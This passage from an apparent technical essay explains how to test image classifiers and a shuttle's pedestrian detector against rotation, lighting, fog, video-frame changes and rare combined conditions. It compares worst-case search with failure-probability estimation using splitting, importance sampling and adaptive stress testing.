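The break-even formula from the discussion of attackers can show how much weight the grid result deserves. The second network loses $a = 2.60$ points under random draws and gains $b = 3.22$ points in the worst case. It makes fewer errors overall only if the worst condition for each image occurs at least

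$$\frac{2.60}{2.60+3.22} \approx 45\%$$

of the time. An attacker who controls the camera could bring that about. A loosening camera mount could not, because the worst rotation differs from picture to picture and the mount would have to find the right one for almost every second image. If the remaining images were upright and centred instead of randomly rotated, the threshold would rise to 79%, since the standard network is 12 points better on unchanged images. For natural rotation, then, the standard network is the better choice of the two, though neither would be acceptable in a shuttle that tilts this much.

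A small example shows how such reversals arise. Suppose that for every photograph, detector A fails under 2% of conditions, while detector B fails under all conditions on 5% of the photographs and never on the rest. When each photograph is tested under one random condition, A's accuracy is 98% and B's is 95%. Under the worst of 10 random conditions, A falls to 82% and B stays at 95%. Under a full search, A falls to zero and B is still at 95%. Across all conditions B makes more than twice as many errors as A, but they all fall on the same photographs, and worst-case accuracy counts a photograph as one failure however many conditions cause it to fail.

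Whether B is the safer detector depends on which photographs it misses. If they all show people in dark coats, B fails those people in every kind of weather, while A exposes everyone to the same small risk. The town would learn more from this pattern than from either score, but it can see it only if the evaluator has kept each detector's answer for every photograph and condition.

### Finer grids and newer networks

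A grid can miss failures between its points, so a low failure count may only mean that the grid was too coarse. To check this, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) repeated some tests with 7,500 combinations instead of 775. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28%. Across nine comparisons on three sets of images, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points, and the ranking of the networks did not change. This supports using the coarser grid to compare models of this kind. However, all of these networks were trained on worst-of-10 examples, so the check does not establish how much a coarse grid misses in a standard network.

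An evaluator can limit the compute this check needs by running it on a sample of photographs. If the finer grid contains every point of the coarser one, accuracy can only stay the same or drop, and the size of the drop estimates what the coarser grid missed. If accuracy drops by 10 points when the spacing halves, worst-case accuracy is lower still, and the evaluator should halve the spacing again before reporting a figure.

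Yang and colleagues also confirmed that gradient search is poor at finding the worst rotations. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 91.8% on unchanged images, 89.9% under gradient search and 69.7% under the 775-point grid.

Most of these early networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and learns how the patches relate. A small shift moves parts of an object from one patch into another, which could make transformers less accurate than convolutional networks. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested both types on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a grid of $9 \times 9 \times 31 = 2{,}511$ rotations and shifts. Both types lost accuracy, including some networks trained on about 300 million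 images. Transformers with patches 16 pixels wide did about as well as comparable convolutional networks, and those with patches 32 pixels wide did clearly worse.

More recent work suggests that sensitivity to rotation persists. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models that take both pictures and text, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, could recognize whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. Gemini did worse on characters from less familiar scripts. With a familiar letter such as C, it identified the letter in its written reasoning before confirming the rotation. When given worked examples, the larger models reported matches too readily. Recognizing a rotation is a different task from naming a rotated object, so these results do not give a worst-case accuracy for current models. They do suggest that good performance on familiar objects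 may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, which matters if a test contains only common types of pedestrian.

Fixing one kind of sensitivity may also leave others in place. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a change to convolutional networks that made them much less sensitive to shifts. The change brought no significant gain for rotation or scaling, and one of the modified networks was less stable under rotation than the original. After such a change, the evaluator should repeat the whole search, including the parameters the developers did not target.

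### Searches over light and viewpoint

Rotating a photograph is easy, but changing the sun's position requires a three-dimensional scene. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) describes a renderer whose exact derivatives allow a gradient search over the lighting. The search starts from lighting measured in a real place and adjusts 147 numbers, 49 for each of three colours, that describe how much light arrives from each direction. It found lighting that made a standard ImageNet network mislabel the object. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a survey of such renderers, notes that this description of light rules out unrealistically sharp patterns.

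Even smooth lighting can be impossible outdoors, and 147 parameters allow many more odd combinations than the shuttle's three. The more informative result in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* is that the search still succeeded when limited to skylight, the range of light that sun and weather produce. Another search in the paper adds up the losses from several camera positions to find a single lighting condition that misleads the network from all of them. Low sun affects every photograph along a street, so the town could use the same approach to search for one sun position instead of choosing a separate one for each pedestrian.

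Networks may fail in searches over viewpoint because they never saw such views in training. The survey describes work by Alcorn and colleagues, who placed three-dimensional objects in unrestricted positions and studied how networks responded to the unusual ones. A failure on an overturned vehicle is unsurprising if all the training pictures show vehicles on their wheels. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) rules out this explanation. Its networks learned from images whose camera positions and lights came from a known uniform distribution, and the search stayed inside that distribution. Small changes in perspective and light still caused widespread failures in both convolutional networks and transformers.

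Even if the training data covered a range of conditions, a developer can't assume that a detector is safe throughout that range. A search inside the range can find a failing condition, but it doesn't show how much of the range fails. The evaluator can then estimate the size of the failing region by testing random conditions near the failure and counting the errors.

### Failures caused by the renderer

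A simulated image can fool a detector for reasons that have nothing to do with weather. The software may draw a hard edge around a patch of fog, put a shadow on the wrong side of a pedestrian, or leave a gap between two surfaces. Random sampling weights these faults only by how often they occur, but a search selects them because they cause errors.

Suppose one rendered image in 1,000 contains a fault that makes the detector miss the pedestrian, and the detector is otherwise perfect. Average accuracy would be 99.9%. If the faults occur independently and each photograph is tested under 775 conditions, 54% of the photographs would have at least one faulty image, so worst-case accuracy would be about 46%. Nearly all of the gap between the two scores would come from the rendering software. Wrong labels have a similar effect if a different person labels each image, because a photograph counts as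 a failure if even one of its many labels is wrong.

Rotating a photograph in software also introduces artifacts. The software has to fill the empty corners, usually with black, and blend neighbouring pixels, which blurs the picture slightly. To check whether the network was failing because parts of the object had been cut off, Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost. Accuracy under the grid on ImageNet was even lower, at 15%. That rules out missing content as the explanation, but not the black areas. When they filled the corners with mirror images instead, networks trained with one kind of filling did markedly worse with the other. A real camera that tilts records more of the street in its corners, so the town should rotate a wider photograph and then crop it, or tilt the camera itself.

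An evaluator who finds a failure can check it in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Look at the image, to confirm that a person can see the pedestrian and nothing is obviously wrong with the drawing.
2. Render the same scene in clear weather. If the detector still fails, the perturbation is not to blame.
3. Change each parameter slightly. A failure that persists from 3.5 to 4.5 degrees of sun elevation is more likely to be real than one that appears only at 4.02 degrees.
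4. Render the same conditions with different software.
5. Photograph a person or a dummy on the route when the sun reaches that height.

*Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021) used two renderers in this way. Its objects had deliberately altered surfaces, so the failures were not natural, but the comparison shows how much results can depend on the software. For one object, the alteration lowered a network's accuracy by 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the renderer that guided the search. In the second renderer it lowered accuracy by 0.72 to 0.76, so most of the effect survived even though the two programs drew the same objects very differently. If a failure appears in only one renderer, the evaluator needs a real photograph to tell which renderer is right. Without one, the evaluator should record the failure as unconfirmed instead of deleting it.

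### Changes between neighbouring video frames

Video provides natural perturbations without simulation. Between frames, the camera moves a little, the object turns, and the light shifts. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021) took one random frame from each of 3,139 videos, and up to ten frames on either side of it. In the first of their two collections, this covered about 0.3 seconds in each direction.

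Four people reviewed the pairs of frames and removed those in which the object, the background or the blur had changed noticeably. They also corrected the labels of 41% of the chosen frames in the second collection, which came from YouTube. Shankar and colleagues then compared accuracy on the chosen frame with accuracy on the worst frame in its group. They modelled this worst-case score on worst-of-$k$, but every condition in it had occurred in the recorded videos.

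On the first collection, a standard ImageNet network scored 67.5% on the chosen frames and 52.5% on the worst ones. Further training on video raised these scores to 80.8% and 65.7%, but the gap stayed at about 15 points. CLIP, which was trained on more than 400 million pictures and captions from the web, scored 95.3% and 89.2%. A network trained specifically to do well on the worst frames had a gap of 6.4 points, about the same as CLIP's, but scored only 36.2% on the chosen frames. A small gap between average and worst-case accuracy therefore indicates a good model only if average accuracy is also high.

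These results counter the complaint that searches find only contrived conditions. Each failing frame was one of about 21 that the camera recorded within a fraction of a second, so an ordinary camera would record such frames all the time. The results also indicate that failures cluster. If CLIP had erred on each frame independently at its 4.7% error rate, about 36% of the groups would have had no errors in 21 frames. In fact, 89% had none, so the errors were concentrated in the other 11%, which averaged several errors per group.

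An earlier study, *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), reported much smaller drops from the same kind of data. Shankar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the earlier study's milder score, which is how often a network that was right on one frame was also right on another frame a given time later. This is closer to average accuracy. Both measurements can be correct. A phone app that labels a single snapshot should be evaluated with the milder score, because a user takes one picture and gets one answer.

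For the shuttle, the evaluator should search for the longest run of missed frames as it approaches a pedestrian, and count the approach as a failure if the run leaves too little distance to stop. Neither score is quite right here, because one missed frame between two correct ones causes no harm if the software keeps the pedestrian in memory for a tenth of a second. In the thickest allowed fog, the danger is a run of about 15 missed frames.

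### From wrong answers to failures on the road

Whether a wrong answer leads to a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 perturbations of camera images and laser scans, first on recorded data and then on a moving Volkswagen Passat. In the camera tests, a network turned each image directly into a steering command. For the recorded test, they applied each perturbation to 3,840 images from a normal drive and measured how much the steering commands changed. For the road test, they altered the live images while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They began with the most severe version of each perturbation and tried milder ones only if the car failed.

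Steering error on recorded images moderately predicted failure on the road, with a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But none of the five combinations of perturbation and severity that looked worst on recorded images were among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. This may overstate the mismatch, because the car drove about once under each combination and more than a dozen ended in failure, so many must have tied for the highest failure rate.

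A filter that keeps only the fine detail of the image had one of the smaller effects on recorded images, with an average squared steering error of 0.10, yet at full severity the car collided after completing 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops on the lens produced an error of 0.80, but the car finished the route at full severity. An evaluator who road-tested only the perturbations with the largest errors on recorded images would have tested the raindrops and missed the filter.

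Part of the reason is that recorded images do not change when the car makes a mistake. On the road, a small steering error moves the car, so the next image shows the street from a slightly wrong position, and the next error adds to the first. A large error on a straight stretch may do no harm, while a small one in a bend can put the car into a parked vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that failures clustered at a few places along the route. They also saw vehicles briefly disappear from the detections of a separate obstacle-detection system that used the laser scanner, and they suspect that even these short gaps caused collisions.

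The study is a limited guide for the shuttle. It used one car on one street, and the steering network had learned to drive on that same street. The simulated fog took about 288 milliseconds per image to produce, over the 33-millisecond limit for live driving, so the camera tests on the road did not include it. Lambertenghi and colleagues also did not search for the worst condition on each recorded image. Their results are evidence against relying on any image-level tests, including average-case tests.

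They also found that training on random perturbations can be enough to repair a system. They retrained the steering network on images with a perturbation and severity drawn at random, then drove both versions in real conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and low sun. The original network failed in 11 of 12 drives, including all three into the sun, and the retrained one completed all 12. This supports the critics of worst-case testing, because the car learned to cope with glare without anyone searching for its most damaging form. But twelve drives are too few to show that the retraining also removed the rare failures.

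A search over whole approaches to a pedestrian, scored by the distance at which the shuttle stops, would serve the town better. This is much slower than testing images. If each simulated approach takes 30 seconds, the grid of 26,840 conditions would take more than nine days on one machine for a single pedestrian and location. The evaluator can use the image-level search to choose conditions for these longer tests, but should add some randomly chosen conditions in which the detector did well, because a condition that seemed harmless in the image tests could still be dangerous.

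## Estimating how often natural conditions cause failure

The retrained car in the Volkswagen experiment completed all 12 drives in bad conditions. Even if those drives had been a random sample of such conditions, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Critics of worst-case testing want evaluators to estimate a failure probability. To do that, evaluators have to decide how many random trials are enough and which distribution to draw them from.

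### The rule of three

The 95% upper limit on the failure probability $p$ is the value at which the chance of $n$ independent draws without a failure, $(1-p)^n$, falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 300 draws without a failure puts the failure probability below about 1%, and a run of 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%.

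Designers of life-critical flight systems have traditionally aimed for failure probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion for flights of one to ten hours. A claim of one failure per billion encounters would need three billion failure-free encounters, which would take one machine about 2,850 years to simulate at 30 seconds per approach.

A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two failures raise it to about $6.3/n$. An evaluator who planned 3,000 draws to support a claim of 0.1% and saw one failure can claim only 0.16%. If the developer then repairs that failure, the evaluator needs new draws. A repeat of the same 3,000 draws with no failures would prove little, because the developer has fitted the detector to them.

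Estimating a probability takes more draws than bounding it. For $n$ draws with failure probability $p$, the relative standard error of a simple count is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an estimate accurate to about 10% needs around 100 failures. If the detector fails once in a million draws, that takes about 100 million draws.

### A failure that needs three conditions at once

Suppose the shuttle's detector fails whenever the sun is below 8 degrees, visibility is below 120 metres and the camera has rolled more than 2 degrees. Of all the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians, 5% happen with the sun that low, 0.4% in fog that thick, and 10% with the camera tilted that far. If the three conditions are independent, they coincide with probability

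$$0.05 \times 0.004 \times 0.1 = 0.00002,$$

or 2 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random draws has only a 2% chance of finding the failure. If it finds none, the rule of three puts the failure probability below 0.3%, which is correct but 150 times the true figure.

Ten million encounters with pedestrians would produce about 200 failures. The town's one shuttle would take 167 years to have that many encounters, and would fail slightly more than once a year. The manufacturer's 2,000 shuttles would together have that many encounters in a month.

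### Multi-level splitting

Kahn and Harris described multi-level splitting in 1951, for problems of particle transmission. It estimates the probability of a very unlikely event with less computation by breaking the event into a chain of fairly likely ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They use a quantity $s$ to measure how close the network is to an error, such as the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The network fails when $s$ reaches zero.

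The procedure for the shuttle would be:

1. Draw 1,000 conditions from $P$, run the detector on each and record $s$.
2. Set a threshold $L_1$ that the worst tenth of the conditions reach.
3. Discard the other 900 and copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, many times over, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. An acceptance rule keeps common conditions more frequent than rare ones, in the proportions that $P$ gives.
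5. Set a higher threshold $L_2$ in the same way, and continue until the threshold reaches zero.

The failure probability is then the product of the shares that passed each threshold:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\big], \qquad L_0 = -\infty,\; L_K = 0.$$

For the three-condition failure, a tenth of the samples would pass each of the first four thresholds and a fifth would pass the last, so the estimated failure probability is $0.1^4 \times 0.2 = 0.00002$. With 50 random changes per copy, this takes about 200,000 runs of the detector. If the changes make the copies nearly independent, the standard error is about 20% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million draws for the same precision.

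Splitting's advantage over plain sampling grows quickly as failures become rarer. At a failure probability of one in a billion, splitting takes about 400,000 runs and has a standard error of about 28%, while plain sampling would need 12 billion draws for the same error. If the detector never fails, the thresholds would keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report the probability as zero.

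The method was tested on a small network that takes six numbers and predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 statements, each meant to hold for every input in a given range, and exact methods had already shown that 172 of them could fail. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per statement missed eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. It reported no violations of the other 328.

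On image classifiers under random pixel noise, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them. Estimating rarer failures, or failures on larger images, took more random changes per copy. Webb and colleagues also tracked one network as they trained it to resist noise of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. After about 20 rounds of training, it became less robust to noise of up to 0.3. Estimating the failure probability only for the noise used in training would not have revealed this.

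*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) reduces the computation further. Its method can work with two samples. At each step it discards the sample with the lower score and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of the other. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, whereas the number of plain draws grows with $1/p$. Testing whether a failure probability is below $10^{-10}$, with a 1% risk of wrongly passing a network right at that limit, takes at most 64 steps. For $10^{-30}$ it takes at most 167.

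With a limit of $10^{-15}$, their test needed an average of 1,000 to 1,500 runs of the network per ImageNet photograph. A standard network passed on 81 of 100 photographs under the mildest noise they tried and on 59 under the strongest. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) describes a later method that uses the network's gradients to make such estimates more efficient. The method helps with weather only if the weather simulator provides derivatives.

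Tit and colleagues also compared their test with an exact verifier on 225 cases from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their test passed nine cases that the verifier had rejected. They attribute this to their probability limit of $10^{-50}$, which was not low enough to exclude these violations. The samples may also have failed to spread out, which would break the guarantee's assumption that each altered copy is independent of the sample it came from. If the violations really are that improbable, they matter for security, because an attacker could construct one, but not for weather, because nobody knows the distribution of fog well enough to distinguish $10^{-50}$ from zero. Webb and colleagues similarly warn that splitting can miss errors that an adversary would find, and recommend it for inputs that arise by chance.

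Neither set of experiments included weather, which is typical. Of the 15 studies in Zhao's table that estimate probabilistic robustness or related measures, 12 use random pixel noise. Only two use changes such as rotation, and both rely on plain sampling with a statistical bound. For weather, splitting and guided search both depend on the detector's confidence falling gradually as conditions worsen.

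### Importance sampling

With only three parameters, the evaluator has a simpler option. Importance sampling draws conditions from a second distribution $q$, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{failure at } \theta]\;\frac{P(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\right].$$

Suppose the evaluator draws a low sun half the time, thick fog half the time and a large roll half the time. All three now coincide in one draw in eight, so 1,000 draws produce about 125 failures. Each failure receives the weight

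$$\frac{0.05}{0.5}\times\frac{0.004}{0.5}\times\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.00016,$$

and $125 \times 0.00016 / 1{,}000$ gives the correct 2 in 100,000. The standard error is about 8%. Plain sampling would need about seven million draws to match it.

The evaluator has to know roughly where the failures are before choosing $q$, and a bad choice can produce an underestimate that looks precise. Suppose the detector also fails in one encounter in 10,000 in ordinary weather, perhaps because a shop window reflects a high sun. Draws from $q$ include ordinary conditions so rarely that 1,000 draws would miss this second failure more than 98% of the time. The evaluator would then report 2 in 100,000 with the same small standard error, although the true failure probability is six times higher. Some draws should therefore come from $P$ itself, so that they include weather in which nobody expects trouble.

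A search can find which natural conditions cause failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model that uses the tests run so far to predict which conditions will cause failure. The method then chooses new tests where the prediction is most uncertain, along the predicted edge of a failure region, and inside predicted failure regions, where it samples conditions in proportion to how often they occur. The search starts with likely conditions and gradually spreads to unlikely ones. It needs only a pass or fail from each test, so it suits a detector that reports no confidence.

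Moss and colleagues applied their method to a network that finds runways in camera images, varying the angle and distance of the approach. They report more accurate estimates than other methods with orders of magnitude fewer tests. They also write that the method is supplementing the US aviation regulator's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

Their final estimate comes from the statistical model, which takes little compute to sample but can be inaccurate for conditions nobody tested. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using the model only to choose $q$ and running the real detector on the final draws. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes such a workflow, which finds the likely failure region, targets it during testing, and then certifies the resulting probability.

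Importance sampling becomes less reliable as the number of parameters grows, because the weights vary more from draw to draw, which is why Webb and colleagues chose splitting. Importance sampling is the better tool for the shuttle's few parameters, such as sun, visibility and roll, but splitting would be better for the positions of 3,000 streaks of rain.

### Searching for the most likely failure

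Search and sampling are less sharply separated in engineering than in the dispute over image models. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The second task combines a search for failures with a probability distribution that gives how likely each one is.

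Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why likelihood belongs in the search. Failures are almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve into any vehicle's lane at the last moment. A search for any crash may return only cases like this. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the sequence of disturbances $\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots$ that maximizes

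$$\prod_t P(\theta_t \mid z_t) \quad \text{subject to the sequence ending in a failure,}$$

where $z_t$ is the state of the simulation at time $t$. A learning program chooses the disturbances and improves by trial and error. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the run ends in a failure, it also receives a fixed reward, and if not, it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided the failure. With a large enough gap between reward and penalty, the program first learns to cause failures and then looks for more likely ones.

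Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. A second version searches for cases where a new system fails but an older one does not. The town could use that version before installing an update to its detector.

For the shuttle, a search for the greatest loss might return a sun at the horizon and visibility of 50 metres. The method would instead return the most likely failure, which is probably near the mild edge of the failure region, with the sun just below 8 degrees and visibility just below 120 metres. The town should fix that failure first.

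In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the idea to a small network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using a wing camera. In 400 ordinary simulations, with four kinds of cloud and random starting positions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. The search still found sequences of altered images that took it more than 10 metres from the line. With pixel changes limited to 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure. At 0.028, it found one after 26 images. At 0.040, it found one after 11 images, and this sequence was scored as more likely because it contained fewer disturbances.

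These ratings assume that a disturbance's probability depends only on its size, which does not suit natural conditions. Julian and colleagues calculated that probability from a normal distribution, then used a verification program to find the pattern of a given size that changed the steering most. This treats the most harmful pattern as being as likely as any other of its size, although random noise would almost never produce it. The "most likely" failure here is therefore still close to a pixel attack. The shuttle's evaluator would avoid this problem by using a quantity that can be forecast, such as visibility.

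An evaluator also learns little about the total failure rate from the most likely failure. Suppose the detector fails in one situation that makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters, and in 50 other situations that each make up 1 in 200,000. The search returns the first, but the others cause 96% of the failures. Engineers call such a collection of individually rare conditions the long tail. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that the method tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to find ones that no driver could avoid. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider range of failures, but an evaluator who wants the total still has to return to sampling.

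### How dawn fog changes the estimate

The figure of 2 in 100,000 assumed that fog, low sun and camera roll are independent. In practice, thick fog and a low sun often come together at dawn. If 60% of the encounters in thick fog happen with the sun below 8 degrees, instead of the 5% that independence implies, the failure probability is

$$0.004 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.00024,$$

or 12 times higher. Ten million encounters would bring about 2,400 failures instead of 200.

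Camera roll may also depend on the season. If the town services the shuttle every spring, the mount will be loosest in autumn, when fog is common. If roll exceeds 2 degrees in 30% of foggy encounters, the probability rises to 0.00072, 36 times the first figure. All three calculations use the same detector and the same overall frequencies of fog, low sun and roll.

Those overall frequencies barely constrain how often the conditions coincide. The three cannot occur together more often than the rarest of them, so the failure probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.4%. An evaluator who fits a separate distribution to each parameter and samples the parameters independently picks one value from this range without evidence.

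The evaluator can preserve the dependence between sun, visibility and roll by drawing past encounters from the shuttle's log and reproducing all three conditions as they were at the time. This dependence includes the effect of commuters who cross the road at dawn. But the log limits how precise the estimate can be. If three years of records contain ten separate mornings with thick fog and a low sun, the true frequency could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the recorded one. Running more simulations cannot narrow that range, although it can make the final figure look more precise.

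### When the distribution is unknown or changes

Defenders of worst-case testing can therefore object that a failure probability is only as accurate as $P$. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for a description of how people will use a system and how often they will use it in each way. Zhao notes that some researchers have estimated such profiles for image models by dividing the possible inputs into cells and measuring how often real data fall in each. A new route has no such data, and data from an old route describe past conditions, which may differ from future ones.

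Part of the objection has a practical answer, because the evaluator can separate what the detector does from how often each condition occurs. If the evaluator keeps every test result, a new distribution requires new weights $P(\theta)/q(\theta)$ but no new runs of the detector. Suppose an evening service doubles the share of encounters with a low sun, while fog and roll stay as likely at a given sun elevation. The estimate for the three-condition failure then doubles, and the town can calculate this before the service starts. It can also compare each month's log with the distribution it assumed.

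Reweighting the results cannot reveal failures caused by a parameter the test leaves out, such as road wetness, but a worst-case search over the same parameters would miss those failures too.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose a way to proceed when the evaluator cannot name one distribution. The evaluator specifies a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible distributions and reports the lowest accuracy that any of them gives. For one image this is

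$$\inf_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \Pr_{\theta \sim Q}\big[f(T(x;\theta)) = y\big].$$

The result lies between worst-case accuracy and the average accuracy under any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, including those that put all the probability on one condition, the result equals worst-case accuracy.

Wang and colleagues draw pixel noise from a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions. A small network sets the centre, spread and weight of each, and they train it to make the classifier err as often as possible. They enlarge each low-resolution noise pattern to the size of the image and keep it within a fixed limit. After training, they draw fresh noise from the mixture and count the classifier's errors on test images.

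The main experiment covered 12 combinations of network and image collection, with pixel changes of up to 16/255. Accuracy was measured only on images that the network classified correctly without noise. It was 83% to 97% under uniform random noise and 52% to 87% under the learned noise. A strong attack reduced it to nearly zero in all 12 combinations. The learned noise is thus much harsher than uniform random noise, but far from the worst case.

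The training does not reliably find the least favourable distribution, so the estimate may be less conservative than the method's name suggests. For one network on CIFAR-10, the main setting, which let the noise depend on both the image and its label, gave a score of 76%. When Wang and colleagues let the noise depend on the label alone, the score was 65%, even though restricting the noise cannot make its worst case more damaging. Other settings for the same network and noise limit gave scores from 37% to 85%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture with few components gives a less conservative figure than their definition requires. An evaluator should treat the result as an upper estimate of the accuracy under that definition.

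The learned noise also does not cover natural changes outside the pixel limit. Seven of the 12 networks scored lower under the mildest motion blur than under the learned noise. On one collection of small photographs, a network scored 53% under the learned noise and 34% under blur. Wang and colleagues suggest that the parts of the mixture could represent fog, blur or low light, but they did not train the mixture on such conditions.

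Letting the distribution depend on the image also brings back much of the attacker whom the critics wanted to remove. Real camera noise can depend on the scene, since dark areas are noisier, but fog does not become thicker because a particular pedestrian is hard to detect. For weather, the test should therefore use the same distribution for every photograph. If that distribution can take any form, the lowest possible average accuracy is the accuracy under the worst single condition.

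The result therefore depends mainly on which distributions the evaluator allows. The town can use its records to limit those distributions instead of learning one that maximizes errors.

| Quantity | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with visibility below 120 metres | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Share of those with the sun below 8 degrees | 30% | 90% |
| Share of those with a roll beyond 2 degrees | 5% | 30% |
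| Resulting failure probability | 0.003% | 0.216% |

At 60,000 encounters a year, this means between about 2 and 130 failures a year. The range is too wide to show that the shuttle is safe, and a single estimate from the middle would not show how wide it is. Tail measures, which give extra weight to the worst part of a distribution, would still need a distribution.

The town should probably address camera roll next, because it has the widest ratio between the highest and lowest values in the table and is the only one of the three quantities that the town controls. If weekly inspections limited roll of more than 2 degrees to at most 1% of these encounters, the highest plausible figure would drop from 130 failures a year to about 4. The town could start these inspections before collecting another season of fog records.

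## How worst-case, average and intermediate scores relate

Searching for the worst condition and estimating a failure probability both take a lot of computation, so it would save computation to measure one score and derive the other from it. This is sometimes possible for pixel noise but much harder for a few weather parameters. Researchers have also proposed intermediate scores, which give bad conditions extra weight without letting the worst one alone decide the result.

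### From an error rate to the nearest error

An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. A boundary in that space separates the points where the model is right from those where it is wrong. Ford and colleagues begin with a flat boundary at distance $d$ from the image. They add Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate $\mu$ is therefore

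$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the model errs on 1% of noisy copies. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is about 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image with 150,528 values. An attacker who can choose the direction therefore needs a change about 1/167 as long as the typical random change, which causes an error once in 100 tries. Spread evenly over the image, the attacker's change would alter each value by 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

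Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the boundaries of real networks are not flat. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. A network trained against pixel attacks deviated most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted.

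They also use a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies fail, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. To increase that distance from 0.23 to 0.5 at the same noise level, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to less than one in 3.5 million. For pixel attacks, a measurable error rate in random noise is therefore a reliable sign that an attacker can find errors nearby.

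This makes the average score a useful check on a search. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared to resist attacks only because they stopped the gradient search from working. None improved accuracy in random noise. The town could apply the same check to a software update. If a search finds far fewer failures after the update but accuracy under random draws has not changed, the update may have made the failures harder to find without removing them. The check can raise a false alarm. The digit-reading network that Mądry and colleagues trained became more resistant to small pixel changes, although its accuracy in noise did not improve.

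### Three parameters instead of 150,000 pixel values

Unlike the distance $d$ in the formula, the length of the noise depends on the number of dimensions. With three dimensions and the same $\sigma$, the typical length is $0.1\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.17, so the nearest error, at 0.23, is now further away than a typical draw reaches. About one draw in seven goes at least that far, but most of those go in a harmless direction.

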